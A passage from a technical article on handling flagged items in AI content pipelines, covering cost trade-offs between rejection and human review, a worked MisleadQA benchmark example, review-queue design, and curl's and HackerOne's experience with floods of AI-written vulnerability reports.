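| Passed by the model and sound | 112 | 108 |
| Precision | 57.5% | 50.8% |

Cho and Lee defend the trade by arguing that "excluding some valid content is preferable to retaining logically flawed questions", because a flawed question would undermine the test. The cost rule supports them, at least for a single candidate. At a precision of 50.8%, rejection is cheaper than even a perfect review if a sound candidate is worth less than about twice the cost of reading one. A single candidate is worth very little when several other wordings of the same question are available.

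The filter is less effective at keeping out defects than the paper's summary suggests. The reported misses were 4.2% of the sample (20 of 480), but the model had already failed half of those 480 items. Among the questions it passed, 10% (12 of 120) were defective. Ranking may remove some of these later.

The 83.6% recall for questions also depends on the even split between passes and failures. If the model marked only 20% of all candidates as failures and the shares within each group stayed the same, recall would be about 56%.

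### How rejection narrows what remains

The main argument against automatic rejection is that false alarms tend to fall on unusual or difficult items. A judge model may mark a question as wrong because the model can't solve it, and a script written for ordinary items will flag valid ones that have an odd format. Discarding every flagged item therefore leaves a set that is easier and more uniform than the one the generator produced.

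In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sound questions, 100 are on unusual topics, and the check wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the unusual ones. Automatic rejection then removes 45 ordinary questions and 40 unusual ones. This is only 8.5% of the set, but it reduces the share of unusual questions from 10% to 6.6%. Generating replacements does not restore the balance, because the new questions have to pass the same check.

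The evidence for this pattern is mostly indirect. By design, a classifier that follows Chow's rule declines the cases that are hardest for it to classify. Bachar and colleagues let their moderation model report doubt when evidence is missing or ambiguous, or when the written policy does not cover a case, so it can send edge cases to people. The AI reviewers of scientific papers were wrong most often about mathematics, so a pipeline that deleted every flagged passage would lose a lot of sound mathematics. None of this evidence measures what remains of a large set of generated items after rejection. A later example shows where 266 warnings fell in one real set.

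Difficult items may also be defective more often, in which case correct rejections explain some of the narrowing. The harm comes from rejecting sound items as well. A team can check for this by comparing the mix of topics, formats and difficulty before and after rejection, and by measuring precision separately for the groups that lose the most.

Narrowing also makes a single V for all items inaccurate in the cost calculation, because the fortieth routine question on a topic is worth less than the only hard one. Narrowing can affect RARE too, despite its spare candidates. All the wordings of a question rest on the same facts, so if the judge has trouble with those facts, every wording may fail and the whole set of facts drops out, which is a much larger loss than one candidate.

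### Whether review only moves the work to people

The pipeline was supposed to save people from reading everything, so whether a review queue is practical depends on how many items the check flags. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyzes the same question for a cheap screening model that passes doubtful work to a more expensive one. The share of items passed on is the denominator of the earlier precision formula, qR + (1 − q)F. At a 5% defect rate, the earlier check, with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, flags 140 of 1,000 items. The next table gives the total cost of four policies for those 1,000 items, with C = 100, V = 20, r = 2 and a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

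| Policy | Reviews | Sound items lost | Defects released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Reject flagged items | 0 | 95 | 5 | 2,400 |
| Review flagged items | 140 | 0 | 5 | 780 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

The queue requires people to read about a seventh of the items, and it saves 95 sound items that automatic rejection would lose. Reading the other 860 as well would cost 1,720 and prevent 500 in harm. This comparison leaves out the cost of running the check, which must stay below 1.22 per item for the queue to cost less than reading everything. The result also depends heavily on C, the cost of a missed defect. If C were 1,000, the five missed defects would bring the cost of the queue to 5,280, and the team should read everything.

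Human review costs money, and reviewers have limited time. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a system that labels e-commerce data, adjusts how readily it sends cases to people so that the number sent fits a fixed review budget.

### Google's limits on false alarms

The objection is stronger when most warnings concern things nobody needs to fix. Google had this problem with static analysis, in which programs look for faults in source code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which covers the company's practice up to January 2018, describes three failed attempts to use a Java tool called FindBugs. The first put warnings on a dashboard that few engineers opened. In the second, a small team sorted each night's new warnings by hand and filed reports on the important ones.

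In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from the backlog. They filed bug reports for 44% of them, but only 16% led to a fix. Many warnings identified real faults that were not important enough to repair. The company concluded that it could not keep sorting warnings by hand at its scale. The third attempt posted warnings as comments during code review, when another engineer reads a change before it is added to the codebase. It ended partly because the tool had lost credibility through false alarms.

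Google set limits on "effective false positives", which are warnings after which the developer took no positive action. The limit depends on where the warning appears. A check may stop the compiler only if it produces no effective false positives and concerns correctness, not style. For a check that comments during code review, they must stay below 10% of its warnings. This rate is not the same as one minus precision, because it includes correct warnings that the developer misunderstood and excludes mistaken warnings that led to clearer code.

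In one case, developers complained roughly once a week that a check had miscounted a function's arguments. The check was right every time, and the complaints ended when the team rewrote the message to explain which placeholder the function accepted.

Developers can press "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each analyzer comment. If "Not useful" clicks on an analyzer rise above 10% relative to "Please fix" clicks, the team switches it off until its author improves it. In early 2018, there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day. In a book chapter on static analysis, Google engineers report an overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%. They also report that developers repeatedly ignored compiler warnings, so Google's Java and C++ compilers no longer show any, and each check either stops the build or appears in code review.

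Before letting a new check stop the build, the team runs it over the entire codebase and fixes every existing violation. A content team can test a proposed rejection rule in a similar way, by running it over items that people have already approved. This will show how many sound items the rule would have rejected.

These limits are much stricter than the 2% precision at which review became worthwhile in the exam example. This is partly because Google's warnings interrupt people working on their own code, whereas a reviewer with a queue has set the time aside. The cost formula also treats each warning separately, while in practice a run of false alarms changes how people read the next one. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a reader's comment about AI code review on the Linux news site LWN, pm215 (2026) argues from experience that a tool's false alarms take time to understand and dismiss, and that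 after enough of them people also ignore the real problems. The commenter recalls that the makers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, aimed for fewer than 20% false alarms and considered more than 30% definitely bad.

Another reader, pbonzini, replied that a higher rate of false alarms is acceptable from a tool that understands more of the code, and that even a false alarm may show where the code needs an explanatory comment. That is a fair point about code, which people will read for years, but it applies less to a quiz question.

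Low precision can lead reviewers to stop paying attention, which raises m, the share of defects they miss, in the cost formula. At a precision of 40%, with C = 100, V = 20 and r = 2, human review costs less than automatic rejection if reviewers are attentive, but more once m exceeds 25%.

### Settings for failed checks in software

Software for building these pipelines usually lets developers set, for each check, what happens when an output fails it. One example is Guardrails AI, a library that runs checks, which it calls validators, on a model's output. Its *Validator OnFail Actions* demonstrates the settings with a toy check for offensive language that looks for two swear words, one of them "damn", anywhere in the text. The check's fix is to delete the word. Because the check matches parts of words, it would also flag the harmless phrase "damning evidence", so the example can also show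 what each setting does with a false alarm.

| Setting | Result for "damning evidence" | Handling rule |
|---|---|---|
| NOOP | The phrase, unchanged, with a log entry | Log only |
| REASK | A new text from the model, which receives the error message | Regenerate |
| FIX | "ing evidence" | Edit |
| FIX_REASK | "ing evidence", since the edited text passes the second check | Edit, then regenerate if the check still fails |
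| FILTER | The failing field disappears and other fields remain | Reject one component |
| REFRAIN | Nothing | Reject |
| EXCEPTION | An error that the surrounding program must handle | Whatever the program does next |
| CUSTOM | The result of the team's own function | Any |

None of Guardrails AI's ready-made settings for failed checks sends an item to a person. A team that wants a review queue has to build it, either with a custom function, which receives the failed text and the check's result, or by catching the exception raised when a check fails. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complex applications because the program can then handle each type of failure differently. A team that picks a ready-made setting will reject, repair or log failed items, perhaps without having considered review.

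*DSPy Assertions* (2023) introduced hard and soft rules to DSPy, a framework for writing programs that chain several model calls. The framework's documentation describes a command for each, Assert for hard rules and Suggest for soft ones. When an output failed a check, both commands asked the model again, with the failed output and an instruction added to the prompt. If the retries ran out, Assert stopped the program with an error, while Suggest logged the failure and carried on. DSPy no longer supports either command.

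Since version 2.6, BestOfN and Refine have replaced them. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, both run a step up to N times and stop early if an attempt scores above a threshold, and Refine also gives the model feedback between attempts. If no attempt reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the highest-scoring one, so an item that failed every time can leave the step looking like any other result. A team that moves from Assert to BestOfN will therefore release failed items instead of stopping, unless it scores the returned item again and decides what to do if it fails.

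### Matching warnings to rules

The table below is for teams that have estimated C, V and r for the intended use. A check may need more than one row, because the same warning can be trivial in a practice quiz and serious in a licensing exam.

| Type of warning | Handling rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hard check proves a fault | Reject or regenerate | Rejection loses almost no sound items |
| A soft check has unknown precision | Review | The decisions also supply the labels for measuring it |
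| A soft check has middling precision and the item is worth more than a review | Review | p lies between the two limits |
| A soft check has middling precision and the item is worth less than a review | Reject, and compare the mix before and after | A review would cost more than it could save |
| Warnings fall mainly on unusual or difficult items | Review | Rejection would narrow the set |
| The suspected defect would do great harm and reviewers miss some | Reject, and consider reading unflagged items too | Each missed defect costs more than many lost items |
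| The suspected fault costs less than a review | Log only | Even a correct warning would not repay the reading |
| Reviewers dismiss most of the warnings | Switch the check off until someone improves it | False alarms teach people to ignore the real ones |

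## A worked example of 266 warnings on 1,100 benchmark questions

Wang and colleagues had two models screen every question in the MisleadQA benchmark, and the published counts are enough to compare handling rules on real warnings. The benchmark tests whether misleading text makes language models give wrong answers. Each item has a multiple-choice question and three short passages. The first is true and answers the question. The second is also true but concerns a different date, place or thing. The third is false. The second and third both point to the same wrong option, called the lure.

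One item is about Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25. The second passage correctly gives the rate a year later as $5.15, and the third wrongly gives $5.15 as the 1997 rate. Two more wrong options come from other years, and the last option is "insufficient information". The second passage must change only the year, because if it also changed the state, nobody could tell which difference a model had overlooked.

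### From 1,100 candidates to 984 questions

The candidates came from four sources. FRED, an economic database run by the US Federal Reserve, supplied 400 items about state minimum wages. SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date or place, supplied another 400. AmbigDocs, which collects Wikipedia passages about different things with the same name, supplied 200, and CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, supplied 100. The team wrote the passages by filling in templates, copying source text or restating it. GPT-6 Astra helped word some of the restatements.

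Scripts then checked the structure of each item, whether the options differed, whether the question gave away an answer, and whether the false passage matched the true one apart from the swapped answer. All 1,100 candidates passed. Next, two models graded every candidate on six criteria. One was GPT-6 Astra, in a new session with no record of how the items were made, and the other was Claude Opus 5.5, which had played no part in making them. The criteria were:

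- the sources support the two true passages and the two extra wrong options
- the question and passages state the date, place or other scope they refer to, and the question does not reveal the answer
- the second passage differs from the first in exactly one aspect of scope
- only one option is correct
- the false passage differs from the first only in the answer, and reads properly
- the two extra wrong options are of the same type as the correct answer but wrong for this question

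An item got a warning if either model marked at least one criterion as a fail. A grade of "uncertain" did not trigger a warning, so the reviewer did not see items with uncertain grades but no fails. Astra flagged 118 items and Opus flagged 239. Both models flagged 91 of the same items, so 118 + 239 − 91 = 266 distinct items got a warning.

One person read all 266 warnings and recorded a decision and a reason for each. The reviewer kept 155 items in which they could not confirm the problem, excluded 64, marked 44 for revision and set 3 aside for further verification. One of the excluded items had overlapping options, even though the scripts had checked that the options differed. A script can compare the wording of two options but may not detect that their meanings overlap.

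A later review withheld 50 more items: the 44 marked for revision, the 3 awaiting verification, and 3 that the reviewer had first kept. The team then compared its records with the release and found 2 more candidates missing from it. That left 1,100 − 64 − 50 − 2 = 984 items, of which 959 form the main set and 25 a separate supplement from CondAmbigQA. Had the team repaired all 44 items marked for revision, it could have released 1,028.

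If every item the team withheld counts as defective, 114 of the 266 flagged items were defective, a precision of 43%. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the two late omissions had warnings. If both did, the count rises to 116, or 44%. Some of the 114 may be sound, since no second person checked the reviewer's exclusions.

### Where the warnings fell

The warnings were concentrated in two of the four sources. In the next table, the "both" column is calculated from the other counts by subtraction, and the last column compares the candidates with the released items.

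| Source | Items | Astra | Opus | Both | Either | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SituatedQA | 400 | 38 | 162 | 32 | 168 | 33 |
| AmbigDocs | 200 | 8 | 15 | 0 | 23 | 8 |
| CondAmbigQA | 100 | 72 | 62 | 59 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 1,100 | 118 | 239 | 91 | 266 | 116 |

Each FRED passage gives one official figure for one state on one date, which leaves little room for a fault in wording or scope.

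CondAmbigQA (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is much less regular. Its entries list the conditions under which different answers to an ambiguous question are correct. GPT-4o drafted these conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and human annotators corrected them. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to who was king of England in 1688 depends on whether the question refers to the time before or after the Glorious Revolution.

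Such conditions can be good for their original purpose and still fail in MisleadQA, which needs two conditions that differ in exactly one respect. One usable pair gives the same film's release dates as a digital download and on disc. The reviewer excluded another item because its conditions differed in both release format and country or region of sale. Of the 64 exclusions, 62 were for problems in the pair of conditions.

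Precision therefore varied greatly by source, and the overall 43% doesn't describe any of the three well. The team withheld nearly all the flagged CondAmbigQA items (at least 73 of 75), about a third of those from AmbigDocs, and only a fifth of those from SituatedQA. Reviewing the 75 flagged CondAmbigQA items kept at most two that automatic rejection would have removed, while reviewing the 168 from SituatedQA kept about 135. The team could not have known this beforehand, but the first 20 or 30 decisions from each source would have shown most of the difference.

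### Comparing the policies

The next table treats the team's final decisions as correct, which makes review look perfect by construction.

| Policy | Items read | Items released | Sound items lost | Defective items released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything flagged | 0 | 834 | about 150 | 2 at most |
| Ignore the warnings | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 116 |
| Review everything flagged | 266 | 984 | 0 | 0 |

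Reviewers read all 266 flagged items, looked at some again later, and saved about 150 from rejection. Review was more worthwhile than automatic rejection if keeping a sound item was worth the effort of more than about 1.8 readings, and more worthwhile than ignoring the warnings if the harm from a defective item outweighed the effort of about 2.3 readings. Both conditions seem easy to meet for a benchmark, because each item takes effort to build and a faulty one can distort the results for every model tested.

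Rejecting every flagged item would also have changed what the benchmark measures. SituatedQA would have shrunk from 400 items to 232, and its share of the main set would have fallen from 40% to 29%, while FRED's would have risen from 40% to 49%. After review, SituatedQA made up 38% of the set and FRED 42%. These shares matter because results differ greatly between the sources. Among questions that models had answered correctly without any passage, the false passage alone led them to the lure in 99.6% of FRED's questions about places, but in 37% of SituatedQA's.

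A fourth policy would reject only the 91 items that both models flagged and release the rest. There is some reason to think a flag is more likely to be right when both models agree. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had GPT and Gemini models look for invented content in two sets of summaries, and asked people to settle cases where a model disagreed with the existing label. When both models disagreed with the label, people sided with the models in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. When only GPT disagreed, people sided with it in 8% and 30%, respectively.

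The fourth policy can't be scored for MisleadQA because Wang and colleagues do not break down the reviewer's decisions by which model raised the warning. The counts by source give only a range. Of the 91 items, 59 came from CondAmbigQA, and the team withheld at least 57 of those. The other 32 came from SituatedQA, and the team may have withheld anywhere from none to all of them. The policy would therefore have lost between 0 and 34 sound items and released between 25 and 59 defective ones.

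Agreement between the models would have helped little in two of the sources. In CondAmbigQA, the team also withheld nearly all of the 16 items that only one model had flagged. In AmbigDocs, the models never flagged the same item, so the policy would have released all 8 items that the team withheld.

Astra's warnings were right more often than Opus's. The team withheld at least 70 of the 118 items that Astra flagged (59%) and at most 103 of the 239 that Opus flagged (43%). Astra is not necessarily the better check, though, because it may have missed many of the defective SituatedQA items.

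### The audit of released items

After fixing the release, the team had six members of the research group who had not helped build the items check 150 of the 959 main items. Two of them read each item independently, and both readers passed 149 of the 150. They disagreed about an AmbigDocs item whose question named Jamie Elliott while the passages named James Harry Elliott. A third person confirmed that this was a fault.

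One fault in 150 is 0.67%. The exact method for small counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 3.7%, so the main set could contain as many as 35 items with the kind of fault the audit looked for. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the steps of this method.

That calculation treats the 150 as a simple random sample, but the team sampled some sources more heavily than others. It checked 30 of the 400 FRED items, 70 of the 367 from SituatedQA and 50 of the 192 from AmbigDocs. The upper limits for single sources are higher. The fault rate could be almost 11% in AmbigDocs, where one of the 50 checked items was faulty, and about 10% in FRED, where none of the 30 was, though FRED's fixed templates make a rate that high less likely.

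The audit was also narrower than the screening. The annotators answered three questions about each item:

- Does the first passage clearly support the correct answer?
- Does the second support the lure under a scope that differs in exactly one element?
- Does the false passage match the first except for the swapped answer?

They took the source facts as given and consulted no outside material. An item would have passed even if it was built on a wrong date in the source, or if an extra option marked wrong was also correct. The 99.3% pass rate therefore shows that the passages nearly always follow the intended design, but it doesn't estimate how many items are free of every defect on the screening list.

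The audit offers some indirect support for the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer had overruled warnings on about 150 of the released main items. The audit's sample should include about 30 of these, and at most one can have failed the audit. But the models may have flagged some of these items for reasons the audit did not cover, such as a missing source.

The auditors did not check the 25 CondAmbigQA items. Nearly all of them went unflagged by both models, so the screening reviewer did not read those either. The absence of a warning is almost the only evidence of their quality, and they come from the source in which three quarters of the candidates proved unusable. Wang and colleagues do at least keep them out of the main results.

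### Keeping every flagged item

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, whose team kept all the flagged items and measured how much they mattered. The benchmark has 2,092 pairs of answers for testing model judges. Each pair has a correct answer and one with a planted error, such as a missing exception to a legal rule. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, and a separate call to the same model rated how hard each error was to spot, from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 4, the pipeline generated the flawed answer again, up to three times. It marked 431 items (20.6%) as low quality because they still had no version rated 4 or higher.

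One of the researchers read all 431 items, confirmed that each contained the planted error and that the type of error was labeled correctly, and kept them all. The warnings could still be right, because they were about the errors being too obvious, which the researcher did not check. The published data includes the warnings, so anyone who uses the benchmark can leave those items out.

The rating was only weak evidence. Across the whole benchmark, its correlation with the judges' performance was −0.115, so they did only slightly worse on errors rated as subtle.

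The researchers then recalculated the scores of seven judges on seven measures without the flagged items, and no score changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The flagged items included 254 of the 523 items whose planted error was an omission, but scores on omissions changed by at most 1.7 points, and only judges with nearly equal scores changed rank. Keeping the flagged items therefore did little harm to the comparisons the benchmark was built to make.

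Flagged items can differ substantially from the rest even when removing them shifts the average only slightly. Removing a share f of the items changes an average by f times the gap between the unflagged and the flagged items. The largest shift, 2.4 points, came from a measure on which about 20.6% of the items were flagged, so the gap there was 2.4 / 0.206, or about 12 points. That measure tests whether judges still choose the correct answer when the flawed one is padded to twice its length. Unexpectedly, all seven judges did better on it without the flagged items, which were supposedly easy.

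Dropping the flagged items would also have left only 269 omission items, making the confidence intervals for that type of error about 40% wider.

The same test would suit MisleadQA. Recalculating its results without the 150 or so items whose warnings the reviewer overruled would show how much the findings depend on one person's decisions. If the results barely changed, a few mistaken decisions to keep an item would matter little, but if the results changed a lot, a second reviewer should read those items first.

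## Setting up the review queue

One person could read all 266 warnings on MisleadQA because the team built the benchmark only once. A pipeline that runs every day keeps producing warnings, and its reviewers may not have time to read them all.

### What the reviewer sees

The pipeline should put everything a reviewer needs to make a decision into one record, so that they don't have to search for the suspected fault or open the source in another window. The next table shows a record for Shintani's entropy question, with an invented version number, source reference and severity.

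| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The whole question as a student would see it, with the answer key marked |
| Flagged component and span | Answer key, "0.881" |
| Check | Rounding script, version 3 |
| Reason | The key is a rounded decimal and the stem has no rounding rule |
| Source passage | Lecture 4, the paragraph that defines entropy |
| Severity | Low, because no other option is close to 0.88 |
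| Proposed fix | Add "Round to three decimal places" to the stem |

With the exact span, the reviewer can go straight to the suspected words, and a later repair step can change only those words. If a script turns out to be faulty, the team can use the version number to find its other warnings. When two checks flag the same item, both reasons belong in one record so that a reviewer reads the item only once. For MisleadQA, separate records would have meant 357 readings instead of 266.

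The reason for a warning should be short, with any longer argument hidden until the reviewer opens it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the free data-transfer software curl, complains that AI-written reports of security flaws are too long even when the issue is simple. He prefers reports in which a person first explains the problem in one brief paragraph. A demonstration that triggers the fault also helps, and AI tools now often supply one.

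For the review interface, hamel.dev recommends showing emails as emails and code with syntax highlighting, keeping the necessary context on one screen, and providing keyboard shortcuts for recording decisions.

### Decisions and reason codes

Five decisions cover most cases. The reviewer should also choose a reason from a short list so that the team can count the reasons, which it can't do with free-text notes.

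| Decision | When to use it | Examples of reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | The item can go out unchanged | No such fault; real but too minor; rule does not apply to this format |
| Edit | A few words are wrong and the rest is sound | Missing condition; wrong figure; unclear wording |
| Regenerate a component | One part is unusable | Distractor is also correct; explanation contradicts the key |
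| Discard | The fault affects the whole item, or repair would cost too much | Source does not support the question; duplicate |
| Escalate | The reviewer cannot settle the case | Needs a subject expert; written standard is silent |

The codes under "dismiss" need particular care. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no real security risk, and classed 3 as not bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

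If curl had recorded only "vulnerability" or "not a vulnerability", the scanner's precision would have been 11%. The more detailed codes show that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to a real problem, and that the scanner's main weakness was judging severity. A team with this result should correct the severity rule and keep the check.

Reviewers can also use "escalate" to avoid difficult decisions. hamel.dev recommends pass-or-fail judgments over five-point scales partly because people choose the middle of a scale to avoid committing. Each escalated item needs a named person who will decide it. That person should also add a rule or example to the written standard so the next reviewer can settle a similar case without help.

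### What to read first

Reviewers should start with the items that have the highest expected loss if nobody reads them. Expected loss is pC from the cost rule, where p is the chance of a defect and C is its cost, taken from the severity field. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Warning | Chance of a defect | Cost if released | Expected loss | Minutes to review | Loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
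| Missing rounding rule | 60% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second correct answer | 40% | 100 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong drug dose | 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Sorting warnings by the chance of a defect would put the rounding warning first, although it matters least. Sorting by expected loss would put the drug dose warning first. But if reviewers can't get through the whole list, they prevent more harm per hour by starting with the warning about a second correct answer, because they can check five of those in the time it takes to check one drug dose.

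HackerOne, whose platform receives reports of security flaws for other organizations, uses a similar order. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026) describes a routing system that weighs a report's severity and the sender's record, then matches the report to an analyst with the right skills. In October 2026, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, even though volume was near its highest ever.

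Reviewers may never reach items near the bottom of such a list, so mistakes in those items' estimated p or C would go unnoticed. Adding a few randomly chosen items to each batch, as hamel.dev advises, gives the team a chance to notice these mistakes.

Within this order, grouping warnings by check helps reviewers notice when a check is faulty. Shintani's rounding script, for example, once reacted to the number in "≥ 0". If a script with that fault flagged 400 questions overnight, a reviewer who saw the warnings together would soon recognize the pattern, instead of dismissing each one separately as they might if the warnings were scattered among others.

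Even after 30 false alarms in a row, up to about 10% of the warnings, or 40 of the 400, could still be right by the rule of three. It is therefore safer to fix the fault in the script and rerun it on all 400 questions than to dismiss the whole group. The team can then dismiss the warnings that disappear and review the ones that remain.

### How many errors a fixed budget catches

Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how many wrong answers people would catch by reading only the most suspicious 10%, 20% or 30% of answers. Three fairly small models each answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which asks for calculations from company filings, such as a change or a ratio. A script compared their answers with the known ones and found between 30% and 40% wrong.

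Wang ranked the answers in five ways:

- **Self-assessment:** the model sees its own answer again, and the signal is how strongly it favors "true" over "false".
- **Output combination:** a trained classifier combines the self-assessment with three measures of how probable the model found the words it wrote.
- **Early probe:** a simple classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it starts to answer.
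- **Probe:** the same kind of classifier reads the average activations over the whole answer.
- **Two-stage:** part of the budget goes to the answers that the output combination ranks as most doubtful, and the rest follows the probe.

The next table gives the percentage of all errors that each ranking caught. The three numbers in each cell are for reviewing 10%, 20% and 30% of the answers.

| Ranking | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
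|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 22, 37, 50 | 21, 36, 48 | 18, 32, 44 |
| Output combination | 22, 38, 51 | 22, 38, 51 | 21, 38, 53 |
| Early probe | 22, 38, 52 | 18, 33, 45 | 22, 39, 52 |
| Probe | 27, 45, 58 | 22, 38, 51 | 26, 44, 58 |
| Two-stage | 27, 45, 58 | 23, 40, 54 | 26, 45, 60 |

Reviewing a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers would catch the same share of the errors, so every ranking helped. But reviewers find fewer errors in each further tenth they read. With Qwen3 and the probe, about 81% of the answers in the first tenth are wrong, compared with 54% in the second and 39% in the third. After people have read 30% of the answers, about 18% of the unread ones are still wrong, so the ranking doesn't make the rest safe to release.

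The probe was most useful for errors that the model repeated consistently. Wang had the models answer each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight new answers matched it. About 19% of Qwen3's answers were confident and wrong. When 20% of answers were sent to review, self-assessment caught 23% of these errors and the probe caught 40%. For Llama, self-assessment caught 7% and the probe caught 26%. Self-assessment did worse there than random selection, which would catch about 20%, because it selected answers that were visibly uncertain.

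A probe needs the model's activations, so only teams that run the model themselves can use one. It also has to be retrained for each task. When Wang moved probes between FinQA and another set of financial questions, they usually did worse than the output signals already available for the new set. Teams that use a commercial model through an outside service can use only self-assessment and, if the service provides them, word probabilities. In Wang's experiment, those signals caught 32% to 38% of errors at a 20% review budget. Larger models might give different results.

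### The capacity sum

If a pipeline generates 10,000 items a day, its checks flag 8% of them, and each review takes three minutes, the 800 reviews will take 40 hours a day. That requires five people reviewing for eight hours each, or seven if each can concentrate on reviews for only six hours.

If the team handles 700 warnings a day, 100 are left over each day. After ten days, 1,000 warnings are waiting, and a new one waits about 1.4 days. Raising capacity to 800 a day would stop the backlog from growing but would not reduce it. To clear it in another ten days, the team would have to handle 900 a day.

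The three minutes cover only the decision. If half the warnings are right and each repair takes a person five minutes, the 400 repairs add 33 hours of work a day.

### The flood of reports to curl and HackerOne

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a paper on filtering security flaws found by AI, briefly describes two queues that broke down. At curl, AI-written submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%, and the project closed its bug bounty, a program that pays people who report flaws. In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software. Agarwal attributes the pause to a volume of submissions that exceeded the capacity for initial sorting.

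The projects' own statements show that false reports were only part of the problem. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes a change from worthless AI reports to a large number of good ones. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions to curl's bounty had been real vulnerabilities, so the team had to read fewer than 7 reports to find one. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, and the team had to read more than 20. The security team had seven members, and Stenberg wrote that assessing a report usually involved several of them and could take from hours to several days.

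According to LWN, reports cost very little to produce with AI, while the bounty paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but moved back after a month. On GitHub, the team could not label reports for its statistics, write comments that only team members could see, or publish invalid reports. A team that builds its own review queue will probably need labels and private comments too.

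The overload continued after the worthless reports stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that both the volume and the quality of reports had risen since March. daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), puts the confirmed rate back at about 15–16%. The project was soon receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. The queue had become harder to manage even though precision had recovered, because a real vulnerability takes more work than a false one. Someone has to confirm it, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation.

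HackerOne gave a similar reason for its pause. Its statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, refers to the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, whereas Agarwal mentions only the capacity to sort them. A better check would not solve a shortage of capacity to fix faults, and might worsen it by finding more real ones.

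curl then closed its intake for the whole of July, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, had announced. The backlog that the maintainers feared did not arrive when they reopened in August, and the first week brought seven reports. Ignoring reports altogether would have been dangerous, however. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that curl would bring its next release forward because one report had revealed a serious flaw.

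Since October 26, the project has handled vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Only more serious ones stay private. Stenberg accepts that attackers will learn about these flaws slightly earlier.

### What to do with the overflow

A content pipeline can handle 100 surplus warnings a day in several ways. To compare them, suppose 5% of the 10,000 items are defective and the check has the same sensitivity as in the earlier example (d′ = 2.56). With the threshold set to flag 8% of items, about 400 of the 800 warnings are correct. The next table uses the earlier costs of 100 for releasing a defective item and 20 for losing a sound one.

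| Response to the surplus | Defects released per day | Sound items lost per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the items | 0 | 0 | A backlog that grows by 100 a day |
| Release 100 flagged items at random | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Release the 100 least suspicious | 16 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Raise the threshold to flag 7% | 16 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Reject the 100 most suspicious | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| Generate 8,750 items instead of 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 fewer items |

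Holding items works during a temporary surge or when nobody needs them soon, but it only postpones the problem if more warnings arrive every day than reviewers can handle.

Releasing the least suspicious flagged items and raising the threshold both let out the same 16 defects. Releasing flagged items is better in practice, because the log still shows which ones had warnings, and the team can sample them later. If warnings differ in severity, the team should release the items with the lowest expected loss, so that an unlikely but dangerous fault stays in the queue. curl has similarly raised its threshold by treating more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs.

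Automatic rejection does the least harm among the 100 most suspicious items, because about 97 of them are defective and a reviewer would add little. That figure depends on the smooth curves of signal detection theory, which may fit real checks poorly at the extremes. Before rejecting its most suspicious items automatically, a team should label a sample of them. It should also monitor whether rejection makes the remaining items less varied.

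A pipeline's owner controls the generator, so they can generate fewer items to match the number of reviewers. This option is easy to overlook, and the curl project didn't have it because it could not slow down the people sending reports.

The remaining option is to add a second automated check that dismisses some warnings before a person sees them. In this example, this is better than raising the threshold only if fewer than 16 of every 100 dismissed warnings are correct.

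Agarwal built a demanding version for security flaws. In its first stage, one AI agent argues that a suspected flaw is real, while two others try to refute it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Later stages add more critics, a practical test and a model from a different family. Over 31 days, this process rejected about 135 of 171 suspected flaws (79%) before anyone reported them.

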